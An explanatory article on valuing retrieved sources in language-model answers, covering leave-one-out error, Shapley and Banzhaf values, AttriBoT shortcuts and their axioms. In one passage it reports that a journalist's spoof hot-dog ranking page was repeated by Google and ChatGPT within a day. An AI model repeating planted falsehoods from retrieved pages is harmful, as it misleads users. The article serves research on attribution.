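# Valuing the sources behind a language model's answers: leave-one-out error, Shapley values and multilinear-extension weights

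## What it means to value a source

Data valuation is an area of machine learning research that scores each piece of data by how much it contributed to a system's results. Much of the earlier work scored training examples. With large language models, the data of interest is often the few web pages or files that a model reads just before answering a question. Scores for those pages, or for the websites behind them, can help an operator clean a collection of documents and help an auditor trace an answer to its origin. Some proposals would also use the scores to pay publishers.

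### How a source reaches an answer

A developer trains a language model by adjusting its parameters, typically billions of numbers, until it predicts text well. The parameters then stay fixed, so the model on its own has no access to yesterday's news or a client's private files. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents for a question and a language model answers from them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it the default way to supply knowledge that a model's parameters lack.

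The work begins before anyone asks anything. The operator splits long documents into passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a question arrives, the system may rewrite it or break it into simpler questions. A search component, the retriever, ranks the passages against the question, and the system copies the best few into the prompt, which is the text the model receives as input. The model writes its answer from that prompt. Lyu, Grafberger and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Data Importance Learning*, put the process into one line. For a question $x$ and a corpus $D$ (the whole searchable collection), the answer is

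$$y = f_{gen}(x, f_{ret}(x, D)),$$

where $f_{ret}$ returns the $K$ highest-ranked documents and $f_{gen}$ is the language model.

Google explains in a guide for website owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in its search engine, work this way. The model also sends out several related searches at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, one might be "remove weeds without chemicals". In the newer systems that Tang and colleagues call agentic, the model decides as it goes whether to search, what to search for and how often. That complicates valuation, because removing one document can change which documents the model searches for next.

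A source can also influence an answer through training. If a developer trained a model on a newspaper's archive, traces of the archive persist in the parameters and can shape an answer even when the prompt contains nothing from the newspaper. Researchers use "attribution" for work on both kinds of influence. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that the term covers two largely separate fields, one that generates citations and one that traces outputs back to training data.

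The effect of a document is much easier to test when it is in the prompt than when it is in the training data. For a document in the prompt, one deletes it and runs the model again. Testing a training document requires training a second model without it, or estimating what that model would do.

A model may give the right answer with or without a certain page because it learned the fact in training, so deleting the page changes almost nothing. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats a score near zero as correct in this case, since the statement did not come from the prompt. To avoid this problem, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wrote test questions about invented places, so that the model had to rely on the documents.

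### Utility functions and coalitions

A source is the unit that receives a score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly score single sentences, but their definition also allows words, paragraphs or documents. For cleaning a corpus or paying a publisher, the natural unit is a document or a group of documents from one origin, such as a website.

Scoring sources requires a rule for how good an outcome is. A utility function $U$ supplies one: it gives a number $U(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the sources, for the outcome when only the sources in $S$ are available. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, set this up as a cooperative game, the mathematician's model of a group that earns something together and has to share it out. The sources are the players, and any subset of them is a coalition, including the empty set and the full set. When source $i$ joins a coalition $S$, its marginal contribution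 is the change in utility,

$$U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S),$$

which can be negative. It is convenient to set $U(\emptyset) = 0$. One can always do so by subtracting the same constant from every value, because the constant drops out of the differences.

With $n$ sources there are $2^n$ coalitions, so ten sources give 1,024 and fifty give more than a quadrillion. Computing $U$ for one coalition takes at least one run of a language model unless $U$ has structure to exploit, and much of the work in this field aims to avoid those runs.

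A document can be made unavailable in two ways. Nematov and colleagues keep the list of fetched documents fixed and delete documents from the prompt without replacing them. Lyu and colleagues delete documents from the corpus, so when one of the top $K$ is deleted, the document at rank $K+1$ moves up into the prompt. If the replacement is just as good, the utility does not fall. The same document can therefore be valued highly under the first rule but not under the second.

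### Influence on one answer, correctness over many

People who ask what a source is worth may want to know which documents shaped a particular answer, or which sources improve a system's answers in general. These questions need different utility functions, and a score that suits one can be badly misleading for the other.

For the answer on the screen, researchers commonly use a response-likelihood utility, which measures how probable the model finds its original answer when the prompt contains only some of the documents. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Let $r_1, \dots, r_T$ be the tokens of the original answer and $Q$ the question. Nematov and colleagues define

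$$v(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r_t \mid r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, Q, S).$$

For each coalition, the experimenter feeds the model the original answer token by token, rather than having it write a new one, and records the probability of each token given those before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 when every document is present. The natural logarithms add up to −1.02. If deleting one document changes only the second probability, lowering it to 0.1, the sum falls to −3.10, and the marginal contribution of that document to the rest is 2.08. This calculation requires token probabilities. Patel and colleagues avoid relying on them because an outside party scoring someone else's search engine may not have access to them.

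The formula does not take into account whether the response is true. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support the statement. If a model misreads an accurate page and writes something false, the misread page caused the statement, though no page supports it. Response-likelihood measures causes in this sense.

A correctness utility measures how right or how good the answers are. Lyu and colleagues compute it on a validation set, a collection $V$ of questions with known answers:

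$$U(S) = \sum_{x \in V} u\big(f_{gen}(x, f_{ret}(x, S))\big).$$

In the simplest case, $u$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and dividing $U$ by the number of questions gives accuracy. One such question is who wrote *Nimmer on Copyright*, a fact that Wikipedia contains. Where nobody has written reference answers, a second language model can act as judge. In one of the utilities that Patel and colleagues test, the system writes a fresh answer for each coalition, and the judge model grades it for qualities such as relevance and completeness. A judge can grade one answer or a thousand, so the number of questions and what to measure are separate choices, although likelihood is commonly used for one answer and correctness for many.

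Correctness is also narrower than quality. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) finds no agreed definition of data quality, although most studies take it to mean that the data is correct or clean.

A single false document can make the two utilities differ. Lyu and colleagues describe asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, who wrote *Old Rambling House*, a short story by Frank Herbert. The model answers correctly from a Wikipedia page that names Herbert. If the page named J. R. R. Tolkien instead, the model would very probably give the wrong name. Suppose the retriever fetches one true page and one false page, and the system answers "Tolkien". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

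| Pages in the prompt | Probability of the original answer, "Tolkien" | Correctness of the answer the model now gives |
|---|---|---|
| True and false | 0.6 | 0 |
| False only | 0.9 | 0 |
| True only | 0.002 | 1 |

Adding the false page to the true one raises the log-probability of the original answer by $\ln(0.6/0.002)$, or about 5.7, which is a very large marginal contribution. If utility measures correctness instead, the same addition lowers it from 1 to 0, a marginal contribution of −1. Adding the true page to the false one changes the log-probability by $\ln(0.6/0.9)$, or about −0.4, because it pulls the model away from the answer it gave. An auditor who wants to know where "Tolkien" came from should therefore look at the likelihood scores, but an operator who used them to decide which page to keep would keep the false one.

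Cases like this already exist on the web. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes writing a spoof article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when users asked. A response-likelihood utility would very probably have given Germain's page the highest value, since the claim started there. A correctness utility would have given it a lower value only if the validation set included a question about hot dogs.

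### Scoring documents or whole websites

That last condition matters for every correctness score, because a document that the retriever never fetches for any validation question has no measurable effect. A corpus may hold millions of such documents. Lyu and colleagues therefore score sources instead of individual documents. They group documents that share an origin (a website, a database, a person who labelled the data) and give each group one score. In their experiments with web search results, they group pages by domain name, so a site's score, which is based on the pages retrieved for validation questions, also applies to its other pages.

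Grouping pages by website also reduces the number of coalitions. Fifty pages from ten websites form $2^{50}$ coalitions if each page counts as a source, but only 1,024 if each website does. However, a single score for a website doesn't distinguish between its pages. A site with a hundred accurate pages and one fabricated page will probably earn a good score, which then also applies to the fabricated page. This matters more when reliability varies widely within a site, and on the open web it varies both between sites and within them.

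### An example with three sources

One small example illustrates all the methods. The question is who wrote a certain short story and when it first appeared. Sources A and B both name the author, which is fact one and earns 6 points. Source C gives the date, which is fact two and earns 2 points. A second copy of a fact earns nothing more. The points measure the quality of the answer, so they are a correctness utility for a validation set of one question. We assume the model knows neither fact from training.

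| Coalition | Facts available | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | none | 0 |
| {A} | one | 6 |
| {B} | one | 6 |
| {C} | two | 2 |
| {A, B} | one | 6 |
| {A, C} | one and two | 8 |
| {B, C} | one and two | 8 |
| {A, B, C} | one and two | 8 |

Document A's marginal contribution depends on which other documents are already in the coalition. A adds 6 points to the empty coalition but none to a coalition containing only B. Any scoring method has to reduce these different contributions to one number for A, and the methods differ in how they do so.

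Sources often overlap as A and B do. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for one question tend to repeat each other's content. Patel and colleagues' utility follows the same pattern as the table. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. A coalition's score for each point is the highest rating among its sources.

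The table leaves out some real situations. Nematov and colleagues test questions that need two documents in sequence. For example, one document names Savrak as the capital of an invented country, another reports sunny weather in Savrak, and the question asks about the weather in the capital. The documents have value only when used together. The table also has no source that lowers the utility, as the false page about *Old Rambling House* did.

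## Leave-one-out error

The simplest way to get one number for a source is to pick one of its marginal contributions and ignore the rest. Leave-one-out error uses the contribution to the largest coalition available, the one that contains every other source. If $N$ is the full set of sources, the score of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i = U(N) - U(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The leave-one-out error of source $i$ is the utility with all sources present minus the utility with source $i$ removed. "Error" here means the drop in utility, not a mistake in the measurement. A negative score means that removing the source increased the utility.

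For a single answer, the usual choice is the response-likelihood utility. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of a source $s_i$ as

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}),$$

where $R$ is the original answer, $Q$ the question and $C$ the retrieved text in the prompt. The three-token answer in the previous section gave a difference of 2.08. Since $e^{2.08}$ is about 8, the model finds that answer eight times as probable with the document as without it.

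With $n$ sources, leave-one-out takes $n+1$ evaluations, one for the full set and one for each deletion. Ten sources need 11 evaluations, compared with 1,024 to evaluate every subset. If the utility is response likelihood, each evaluation is a single forward pass over the prompt and the existing answer. A correctness utility takes more computation because the system has to write and grade a new answer after each deletion. For training data, researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining.

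In the three-source example, deleting A leaves B and C, which still earn 8 points, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Deleting C leaves 6 points, so C scores 2. The scores add up to only 2, although the sources together earn 8, and C ranks first even though it has the less valuable fact.

The score correctly measures how much utility would be lost if only this source were removed. That is what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to drop one page, and dropping A alone loses nothing. But the remaining scores can change after a deletion. Once A is gone, B's score rises from 0 to 6, because the utility is 8 with B and C but only 2 with C alone. An operator who deleted both A and B based on the original scores would lose three quarters of the utility.

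The scores can also add up to too much. The question about the weather in Savrak needs two documents, so deleting either one ruins the answer, and each gets full credit for it. Patel and colleagues point out that the scores need not sum to the total utility, which is awkward for anyone dividing a fixed payment.

### Sources that repeat each other

The more often sources overlap, the more the zeros for A and B matter in practice. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted copies of facts in long documents with charts and tables, such as financial reports. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions had a required fact that also appeared outside the location marked as evidence. In a second benchmark, which supplies candidate quotes retrieved for each question, the figure was 28%. These rates are based on a language model's labels. Two human reviewers checked a sample,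 and their corrections would raise both rates to roughly a third.

Yuan and colleagues then covered parts of the pages with gray boxes and asked four models the questions again. Between 41% and 56% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct when only the marked evidence was hidden, but not when every known copy was hidden too. In all those cases, leave-one-out with a correctness utility would give the marked evidence a value of zero, even though the answer depended on the fact it stated. The samples were small (25 to 32 correct answers per model), and all the questions had a known copy of the evidence in the input. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, also showed the effect.

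Deleting sources also can't show which copy of a fact the model used. If A and B state the same fact, the results of removing A, B or both may be the same whichever one the model used.

One remedy is to delete copies as a group. Removing A and B together lowers the utility from 8 to 2, so the pair scores 6 and C scores 2. These scores correctly sum to 8, although the method doesn't divide the 6 between A and B. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before computing leave-one-out scores. This is easy for verbatim copies but much harder when a sentence restates a chart. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that found about 55% of the pages with copies, and about 68% of the pages it flagged did contain copies.

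*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case to show the failure. The question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two sentences give the dose and two name the medical officer. Leave-one-out scored these four sentences between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as a sentence on hallway lighting. Their estimated Shapley values, which average over many coalitions, were between 0.5 and 0.8. The utility came from a small neural network trained to rate sets of sentences, so the case illustrates the formula more than the behavior of a language model.

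On ordinary benchmark questions, the same researchers found almost no difference between Shapley values and leave-one-out error. They measured how often each method ranked a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, Shapley scored 0.784 and leave-one-out scored 0.779. On MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, the two scores were equal to three decimal places. At least on these datasets, redundancy can badly distort individual scores with little effect on the average ranking.

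The model's own memory acts as one more copy of a source's information. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, warn that the near-zero scores this produces could lead a system to discard evidence needed to check the answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that leave-one-out is a poor guide to whether an answer came from a passage or from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. Deleting all the retrieved text at once did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751.

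### AttriBoT: cheaper scores for large models

Even $n+1$ passes can require a lot of computation. The HotpotQA prompts that Liu and colleagues used contain about 41 sentences on average, so scoring every sentence behind one answer takes about 42 passes through a model with 70 billion parameters. They developed AttriBoT, a collection of techniques that approximate these scores with less computation.

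Suppose a prompt has 40 sentences in ten equal paragraphs. The model already processes the full prompt when it writes the answer, so that pass adds no computation. Each of the 40 deletions requires another pass over the remaining 39 sentences, so the model processes 1,560 more sentences in total. The computation per sentence is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so processing less text or using a smaller model reduces the total.

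**Caching.** A standard language model processes text from left to right, and its internal results for each token (the "keys" and "values") depend only on that token and the ones before it. If sentence 30 is deleted, the model can reuse its stored results for sentences 1 to 29 and recompute only what follows the gap. Averaged over all deletions, this halves the work in theory, and Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times. The scores are the same apart from rounding.

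The hierarchical shortcut first deletes whole paragraphs, one at a time. It keeps the few whose removal hurts most, joins them into a short prompt, and deletes single sentences from that. With two of ten paragraphs kept, the model makes ten passes over long prompts and eight over very short ones. The shortcut relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. But sentences in discarded paragraphs never get their own scores, and a kept sentence whose only duplicate was in a discarded paragraph will look more necessary than it was in the full prompt.

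A smaller model from the same family can serve as a proxy for the large one. The proxy assigns probabilities to the answer that the large model wrote, with and without each source, so it doesn't have to be able to write the answer itself. On HotpotQA sentences, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Proxies from a different family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, did somewhat worse. This matters to outsiders studying a commercial model, who may not have access to a smaller model from the same family.

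The last shortcut uses a smaller proxy model to shortlist sources, which the large model then rescores. This brings the scores of the shortlisted sources closer to the real ones, but an important source is lost if the proxy leaves it off the shortlist. A ten-source shortlist from the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of the sources that stood out in the large model's own scores.

For the 40-sentence prompt, the cost formulas in Liu and colleagues' paper give the following savings:

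| Method | Sentence-readings | Theoretical speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 1,560 by the 70B model | 1 |
| Caching | 780 by the 70B model | 2 |
| Paragraphs first, two of ten kept | 416 by the 70B model | 3.8 |
| 8B proxy | 1,560 by the 8B model | 8.8 |
| 8B proxy, then the 70B model on ten sentences | 1,560 by the 8B model and 90 by the 70B model | 5.8 |

The shortcuts reduce different parts of the computation, so they combine well. Liu and colleagues tested them with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on about 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and QASPER (questions about research papers). For each answer they computed the exact scores, used a statistical test to pick out the unusually high ones, and checked how high those sources ranked by approximate score. The fastest combinations ran more than 300 times faster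 than exact leave-one-out, and scoring an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, needed orders of magnitude more computation to match the exact scores equally closely. Measured against the passages that people marked as important in HotpotQA, a 300-fold speedup lowered ranking precision by only about 10%.

What AttriBoT approximates is still leave-one-out. Sources A and B would get their zeros sooner.

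### Whole websites and a validation set

To measure a website's value across many questions, one uses accuracy instead of the likelihood of a single answer. Lyu and colleagues did this with questions drawn from Wikipedia, grouped by the relation they ask about, such as "author" or "place of birth". For each question they retrieved 50 pages from the Bing search engine. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote a separate answer from each page, and the final answer was the majority vote among the ten highest-ranked pages. To score a website, they removed all its pages, let lower-ranked pages move up, and recorded the change in accuracy on the validation questions. As a baseline for their own pruning method, they dropped every site that scored below a cut-off. Once the page-level answers are stored, removing a site only requires recounting the votes.

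Many sites score exactly zero under this scheme. Some never reach the top ten for any validation question. Others do, but removing them doesn't change any answers. For example, if seven of ten pages give the right answer and one of the seven is removed, the right answer still wins, even if the replacement page is wrong. Redundancy has the same effect here as it had on A and B. The scores also change in fixed steps, whose size depends on the number of validation questions. Lyu and colleagues kept only relations with at least 500 questions and used half of them for validation. With 250 validation questions, one changed answer shifts the score by 0.4 percentage points, so no score can fall between 0 and 0.4.

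Scores close to zero may be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise from the model, which may answer the same question differently on another run, from noise due to the choice of questions, since another equally good set would have given a different accuracy. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the first, but only adding questions reduces the second. In Wang's example, a model that answers 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly is not reliably better than one that answers 50, because the count has a standard deviation of about 5.

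Leave-one-out has an advantage here, because both measurements use the same questions and most of the answers don't change. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends working with the difference on each question in such comparisons. Suppose that removing a site turns five of 250 answers from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The score is $2/250$, or 0.8 points, and its standard error is

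$$\sqrt{\frac{8/250 - (2/250)^2}{250}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 4 points if the system answers a third of the questions correctly. The paired comparison is far sharper, and the site's score is still indistinguishable from zero.

A language model used as a judge can also add noise. Patel and colleagues describe two answers that mean the same to a human reader but received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 from the judge. A source whose deletion changes only the wording of an answer could therefore appear to contribute a lot.

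The same problem arises when valuing training data. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, computed leave-one-out scores for training images in five runs that differed only in the random choices made during training. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of about 0.001. Shapley values did little better, at 0.038. Scoring the sources in a retrieval system avoids this randomness because it requires no retraining, but each leave-one-out score still depends on just two measurements, $U(N)$ and $U(N \setminus \{i\})$. An error in $U(N)$ shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking, while an error in $U(N \setminus \{i\})$ directly changes the score of source $i$.

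Pruning makes this worse, because an operator who scores hundreds of sites and deletes the lowest will delete some that scored low only by chance on the validation questions. Lyu and colleagues measured the pruned system on the other half of the questions. This keeps the selection from inflating the reported accuracy, but a good site that scored badly by chance on the validation half would still be lost.

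## The Shapley value

Leave-one-out gives A and B a score of zero because it measures each of them only when the other is present. The Shapley value also counts what a source adds to smaller coalitions, down to the empty one. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to work out what each player could expect from a cooperative game. For $n$ sources, the score of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\big].$$

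The fraction is a probability. Suppose the sources arrive one at a time in random order, and each earns whatever it adds to the utility on arrival. The fraction is the chance that exactly the sources in $S$ arrive before $i$: there are $|S|!$ ways to order the earlier ones and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to order the later ones, out of $n!$ orders in total. The Shapley value is therefore a source's average earnings over all arrival orders. The three-source example has six:

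| Arrival order | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The scores sum to 8, the utility of all three sources together. The ranking is the reverse of the leave-one-out ranking. C scores 2 under both methods because it adds 2 points to every coalition.

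Answering the question about the weather in Savrak requires both documents, so whichever is added second gets credit for the full utility. Each document is second in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is half the utility, whereas leave-one-out gives each document full credit.

Nematov and colleagues compared Shapley values with leave-one-out error on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering benchmark, with ten documents per question. They searched exhaustively for the two to five documents whose joint removal made the original answer least probable. The documents with the highest Shapley values included 70% to 80% of these, depending on the model and the number removed, compared with 52% to 62% for leave-one-out. Five of the ten documents were relevant to each question, so their content probably overlapped considerably. That may be why the gap between the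 methods is much wider than the one Chen and colleagues found on HotpotQA.

### Four axioms

Averaging over arrival orders may seem an arbitrary choice. The usual argument for it is that no other scoring rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once. (Shapley's own list had three, because one of them covered both efficiency and null players.)

Efficiency means that the scores add up to $U(N)$, so a payment divided according to them is used up exactly. Because $U(\emptyset)$ is set to zero, publishers share only the improvement over the model's performance without sources. If the model could get 5 of the 8 points from memory, the publishers would share the other 3.

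Symmetry requires that two sources get the same score if swapping one for the other never changes a coalition's utility. A newspaper that broke a story and a website that copied it word for word would normally get the same score, since the utility function does not depend on who published first.

A null player is a source that adds nothing to any coalition, and its score must be zero. For example, a page that the retriever fetches but that never affects the answer scores zero. Source A is not a null player, but leave-one-out still gives it a score of zero.

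Additivity concerns two utility functions for the same sources. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two functions, then

$$\phi_i(U_1 + U_2) = \phi_i(U_1) + \phi_i(U_2).$$

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, explain additivity with test questions. If overall performance is the sum of performance on each question, a source's overall score should be the sum of its scores on each question. A publisher's monthly total is then the same whether the operator calculates it nightly or all at once.

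### Why only one rule satisfies them

The uniqueness proof breaks the utility function into simple pieces. For any group $R$ of sources, let $v_R(S)$ be 1 if $S$ contains all of $R$, and 0 otherwise. Every utility function is a weighted sum of such pieces, an observation of Shapley's that Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, also uses. For the three-source example,

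$$U = 6v_{\{A\}} + 6v_{\{B\}} + 2v_{\{C\}} - 6v_{\{A,B\}}.$$

The last term subtracts the 6 points that would otherwise count twice when A and B are both present. In this term, C is a null player and scores 0. A and B are interchangeable, so they score the same, and efficiency requires their scores to sum to −6, so each gets −3. The first three axioms determine the scores in every other term in the same way, and additivity then gives totals of $6-3=3$ for A, 3 for B and 2 for C.

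Shapley proved his theorem for games in which two separate coalitions never lose by joining. Overlapping sources break this condition, since A and B earn 6 each alone but only 6 together. In *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Dubey (1975) proved the theorem for all games, so it also covers sources that repeat each other or do harm.

One might object that an operator has a single utility function and no reason to care how a scoring rule treats others. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms are needed only for games built from the operator's own game and its subgames, which are the same game played with fewer sources. Hart and Mas-Colell found a derivation that needs nothing but the game and its subgames. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes it. Give each coalition a number $P(S)$, called its potential, with $P(\emptyset)=0$, and require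 that

$$\sum_{i \in S}\big[P(S) - P(S \setminus \{i\})\big] = U(S)$$

for every coalition. This fixes the potentials one after another, starting with the smallest coalitions. In the example, A and B have potentials of 6 each and C has 2. The pairs have 9 for {A, B} and 8 for each of the other two, and the full set has 11. The Shapley value of A is then $11 - 8 = 3$, and that of C is $11 - 9 = 2$. In other words, the Shapley value is leave-one-out error computed on the potential instead of the utility.

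Young showed that additivity can also be replaced by the condition that a source's score never falls when its marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this condition. A publisher with no opinion about adding games together may still find the condition reasonable.

### A misreading of additivity

Nematov and colleagues write that these axioms are "generally not satisfied" in retrieval-augmented generation, because the log-likelihood utility is not additive and documents interact. When they discuss earlier methods, they describe additivity as the requirement that

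$$U(S_1 \cup S_2) = U(S_1) + U(S_2)$$

for coalitions with no source in common. That is a condition on the utility function. The axiom is a condition on the scoring rule, and it involves two utility functions. The same paper states it correctly elsewhere, as a property of combined games.

The three-source example fails their condition, because $U(\{A,B\})$ is 6 while $U(\{A\}) + U(\{B\})$ is 12, but its Shapley values still satisfy all four axioms. If a utility function did meet the condition, the Shapley value would be unnecessary, because each source would add the same amount to every coalition and leave-one-out would give the same scores. Game theorists call such a function an "additive game", as Neyman, Dubey and Weber do in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1981). The similar names may have caused the confusion.

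The guarantees therefore hold for language models too. They apply to any table of utilities, however strongly the documents interact, but they don't determine which utility function to use. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, stress that the axioms guarantee fairness only within a given game. In the *Old Rambling House* example, the response-likelihood utility gives the false page a Shapley value 6.1 higher than the true page's, and those scores satisfy every axiom.

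In one experiment by Nematov and colleagues, two documents described the traditional greeting of an invented place in different words. Whichever came first in the prompt got the higher score, and swapping them reversed the scores. The model's answer had followed the wording of the first document, which probably made that document better at predicting the answer. The two were therefore not interchangeable under a response-likelihood utility, so the unequal scores did not violate the symmetry axiom, which applies only to interchangeable documents. A publisher who was told that identical information earns identical pay would still have reason to complain.

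### Other ways to weight coalitions

Data valuation researchers give up efficiency more often than any other axiom. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that it isn't essential in machine learning, because finding bad data requires only a ranking, and multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged. There may also be no payoff to divide when the scores measure contributions to accuracy rather than money.

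Without efficiency, many rules qualify. Neyman and colleagues characterized the whole family, the semivalues. Each of them averages marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\big[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\big], \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}w_k = 1.$$

The second equation makes the weights of all the coalitions sum to one. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are all semivalues. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every coalition of the other sources. The last three columns show the share of the total weight on coalitions of a given size when there are ten sources.

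| Score | Weight $w_k$ of one coalition of size $k$ | Empty coalition | All coalitions of 4 | The coalition of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $k=n-1$, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shapley | $1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{k}\big)$ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{n-1}$ | 0.2% | 24.6% | 0.2% |

Shapley treats all sizes alike, while Banzhaf concentrates on middling sizes because most coalitions are of middling size.

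All three scores can be derived from one formula in Kwon and Zou's paper. The formula gives the average amount that source $i$ adds when each of the other sources is included independently with probability $t$. This average is the leave-one-out score at $t=1$ and the Banzhaf value at $t=1/2$. Averaging it over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

Now add a source D to the example, a third copy of the author's name. A contributes 6 points if B and D are both absent, which happens with probability $(1-t)^2$, and otherwise contributes nothing. Its Shapley value is

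$$\int_0^1 6(1-t)^2\,dt = 2,$$

and its Banzhaf value is $6 \times \tfrac14 = 1.5$.

| Score | A, B and D, each | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Banzhaf | 1.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

With only two copies, the Banzhaf scores happened to equal the Shapley values. With three, the Banzhaf scores no longer sum to the total. With ten, each copy would get 0.6 under Shapley and about 0.01 under Banzhaf. The copies' Shapley values would still sum to the fact's full 6 points, but every copy would now rank below C. A source with valuable but widely available information can therefore have a low Shapley value.

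An operator might scale up the Banzhaf scores so that they sum to 8, which gives each copy about 1.85 and C 2.46. But if the operator scores the two facts separately and scales each set of scores to its own total, C gets 2. The payments now depend on how the operator groups the questions, which additivity was meant to prevent. Efficiency is therefore harder to give up when dividing money than when cleaning data.

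Scores also depend on how many sources take part. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, studied one fixed dataset as more datasets from a common population join it. They assume utility varies smoothly with the mix of data. A dataset added to $k$ others then shifts the mix by an amount proportional to $1/k$. Averaged over all sizes, its Shapley value shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$, where $n$ is the total number of datasets. Going from 10 datasets to 1,000 would divide the leading term by about 38. It is therefore unwise to compare raw scores from collections of different sizes.

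### Data Shapley, Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

Researchers brought these scores to machine learning to value training data, with utility defined as the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of the data. Ghorbani and Zou called their version Data Shapley. They wanted a fair basis for paying people, such as patients, whose records train a model, and they argued that leave-one-out did not meet the conditions for fairness. Their formal argument has a gap because they omit the efficiency condition, and leave-one-out satisfies the three conditions they do list: symmetry, additivity and the null player condition.

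Their experiments give stronger support for Data Shapley. In three datasets with some wrong labels, they inspected training examples from the lowest score upward. They found the wrong labels with the fewest inspections when they used Data Shapley scores. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for one type of model but were little better than random inspection for the other two.

Ghorbani and Zou also scored whole groups of records, much as one might score websites. The records came from 22 British health centers, and the task was to predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham center had a clearly negative score. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than the others. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that the score reflects this unusual group of patients, so a negative value need not mean that the records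 were wrong.

Kwon and Zou proposed Beta Shapley because they thought Data Shapley gave too much weight to large coalitions. One more training example hardly changes a model already trained on many, so random noise can hide its effect. They tested this on sets of 200 examples with 10% of the labels flipped. The marginal contributions of clean and mislabeled examples differed clearly in small coalitions, but in coalitions of more than 150 examples the two groups were hard to tell apart.

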